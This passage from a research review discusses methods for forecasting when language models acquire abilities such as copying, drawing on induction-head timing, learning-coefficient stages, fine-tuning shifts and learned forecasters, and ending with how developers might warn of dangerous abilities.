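Howe looked for the same order in ordinary language models, using five Pythia training runs of models with up to 410 million parameters. After 1.07 billion tokens, the models had formed the previous-token head but could hardly copy. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, all five could copy. Two generations of OLMo models showed the same order. This is evidence that the head also comes first in ordinary models. However, all of these models were able to learn copying, so they cannot be used to test for false alarms, in which the head forms but copying never follows.

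Forecasts by seed cannot be tested either, because each recipe had a single run. When two runs differ in both seed and recipe, a forecaster cannot tell which caused a difference in timing. The checkpoints were also too far apart. The token count almost doubled between the checkpoints at 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, so a 1.31-fold spread between seeds could fall entirely between them and go undetected.

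The PolyPythias collection removes part of this problem because it has ten seeds per size. Copying may again appear between two early checkpoints, but Baherwani and colleagues found other abilities that appeared at very different times in these runs, and some small models never gained them. Researchers could look for warning signs in earlier checkpoints and test how well those signs separate the runs that gained an ability from the runs that didn't. They would need to test every checkpoint for the ability. Baherwani and colleagues saved effort with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the stretch of training in which the ability could have appeared, but this works only if a model keeps an ability once it has it. That may not always hold, since Howe found that the smallest Pythia model partly lost its copying heads late in training.

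### Forecasts from the recipe alone

Some of the timing is predictable before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes *B* (the number of texts per step) and context sizes *C* (the number of tokens in each text). They found that copying heads begin to form after about

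steps = e<sup>13.26</sup> / (*B*<sup>0.37</sup> *C*<sup>0.62</sup>)

With a batch of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, since each step uses twice as many. Model size made no significant difference, and three seeds gave similar times.

The predictions correlated with the observed token counts at 0.986, across batches of 500 to 2 million tokens. Over a range this wide, the correlation can be high even if individual predictions have sizeable errors. For Pythia, with batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found no sign of copying heads at 1.07 billion. The disagreement over OLMo is larger. Aoyama and colleagues thought the change had probably happened before its first public checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, while Howe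 found copying still below the threshold at 8 billion. Different criteria may explain some of the disagreement, since Aoyama and colleagues looked for the start of the rise in attention and Howe looked for a fixed amount of copying.

The training recipe can also determine whether the heads form. They never formed in models trained on texts of 16 tokens or fewer. In models trained on artificial text, they did not form when a repeated token was followed by the same token only 10% of the time, however often tokens repeated. A model trained on such text and one trained on ordinary text might look alike while both were learning word frequencies, but anyone who had examined the data could predict which would learn to copy.

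### Finding stages without knowing the mechanism

Howe's method needs a known mechanism, which most abilities lack. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a measure that does not, the local learning coefficient. It describes how fast the set of nearby good weights shrinks as the required loss gets stricter. If *V*(*ε*) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum, then for small *ε*, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

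*V*(*ε*) ∝ *ε*<sup>*λ*</sup>

where *λ* is the coefficient. Some examples with two weights:

| Loss near the minimum | *λ* | How many times smaller the volume gets when *ε* falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> | 1 | 100 |
| *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>4</sup> | 3/4 | 32 |
| *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> | 1/2 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same Hessian at the minimum, because *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>4</sup> has no curvature at zero, but their coefficients differ. The coefficient is lower when more changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, and one can also read it as a measure of the model's complexity. To estimate it, the researchers move the weights randomly near a checkpoint and record how much the loss rises on average.

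Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage, up to step 900, and common short sequences in the second, up to step 6,500. Previous-token heads developed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and copying heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The researchers found no important change in a fifth stage. Runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

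This method mostly describes training after the fact. The researchers found the boundaries on a smoothed curve of the run, and an observer can recognise a plateau only once the curve has left it. A change in the coefficient also doesn't indicate which ability is forming, so they had to test for that separately. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) addresses whether the theory behind the coefficient could predict when a network will grok.

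A more promising sign for forecasters is that the heads that later did the copying began passing information to each other during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had the later model. A forecaster would have to search every pair of heads and risk false alarms from pairs that never develop an ability.

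### Fine-tuning small models to see where the jump moves

All these methods follow a single run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used models that scored at chance level to predict when larger ones would improve. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the jump in its score appear at a higher pre-training loss, and so in a weaker model. More fine-tuning data shifts the jump to even weaker models. The researchers measured this shift for several amounts of data, then extrapolated to almost no data, which corresponds to ordinary prompting.

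They described the score of a model with loss *L* as flat up to a corner and then rising in a straight line:

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *B* is the score before the jump, *A* is the slope after it, and *E* is the loss at which it begins. With *D* fine-tuning examples, *E* moves according to

*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)<sup>*α*</sup> + *C*

After fitting the constants, they set *D* to the number of examples in a normal prompt.

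Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tasks, the predicted corner was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to test how far ahead the method could predict. It worked with models that had used 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU and 3.9 times less on school mathematics, but on the other two tasks it needed models that had used about half as much compute as the first successful one. If data grows in proportion to model size, four times the compute means about twice the parameters.

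A margin of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues predicted that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at a loss about 0.15 below that of its 70-billion-parameter version. They converted this to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that sc, an error of 0.1 in loss would change the estimated size by well over a factor of two. They could not check this forecast on their models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

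Another of their tests comes closest to the case of two small models with the same score. It used two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data, and the 3-billion-parameter models of both versions were still at chance on MMLU. The method used these models, with loss measured on the same text for both, to predict correctly that the second version would improve at a higher loss than the first. The result is encouraging, but a random guess would have picked the right version half the time.

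It is still unclear to Berti and colleagues and to Snell and colleagues whether fine-tuning shifts the jump by bringing out an ability the model already has or by speeding up its development. The answer would matter for comparing training recipes, because models with higher weight decay can learn more from fine-tuning at a similar loss. Fine-tuning might therefore make them look closer to an ability than they are when tested by prompting. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

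### Learning to forecast from earlier runs

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a forecasting network on 144 finished DataDecide runs. The network uses a model's scores over the first 20% of a run, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, to predict the scores for the rest of the run. It also gives a range for each prediction. The ranges meant to cover 80% of outcomes covered 77.6%.

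The network predicted which of two models would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for an ordinary S-shaped formula, even though the formula received the true future loss. But the pairs included models of different sizes and recipes, and many pairs probably already differed in score at the 20% mark. Testing what happens after an early tie would require keeping only the pairs that were level at that point.

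About 90% of the improvement over the formula came from learning the shapes of earlier score curves, and 10% from the individual token probabilities. The average loss added nothing to the scores. This supports the argument that there can be useful differences behind equal average losses, though the gain from token probabilities was small. The forecaster also worked on tasks not seen in training and on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. However, all the tasks were multiple-choice or similar, and a method that learns from past curves may fail on an ability that develops differently from all of them.

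Token-level measures also helped in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which predicted how models would later rank on reasoning tasks. Loss on web text had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the later results, and rBridge, the measure from Koh and colleagues, had 0.33. The best single measure reached 0.54. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the small trial runs, that means ordering about 69% of pairs correctly, compared with about 62% for loss. This measure scored models mainly on how well they agreed with a stronger model on rare tokens, where Pythia runs with different seeds also disagree most. rBridge's weak result suggests that its success in ranking the DataDecide datasets may not carry over to other collections of models.

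### What developers can do with these methods

Developers' best-known successes in forecasting concern abilities that small models already have. Snell and colleagues contrast their own forecasts, which extended to models with four times the compute, with those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. OpenAI predicted results for a model with 1,000 times the compute, but on a task where smaller models had already begun to improve. The tests of partly trained models in companies' safety policies can detect a dangerous ability soon after it appears. To warn of an ability before it appears, developers would have to add fine-tuning or an internal signal with a known false-alarm rate.

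That rate is hard to measure for the largest models, because a developer usually trains only one of each and has no comparable run in which the ability cannot arise. Howe proposes building a library of such runs by removing the relevant material from the training data or changing the architecture. Using small models would make this affordable, but the developer would then have to show that an alarm tested on them works on the largest models. Each alarm would also need a known internal precursor to detect, and researchers have not found one for most of the abilities that worry developers.
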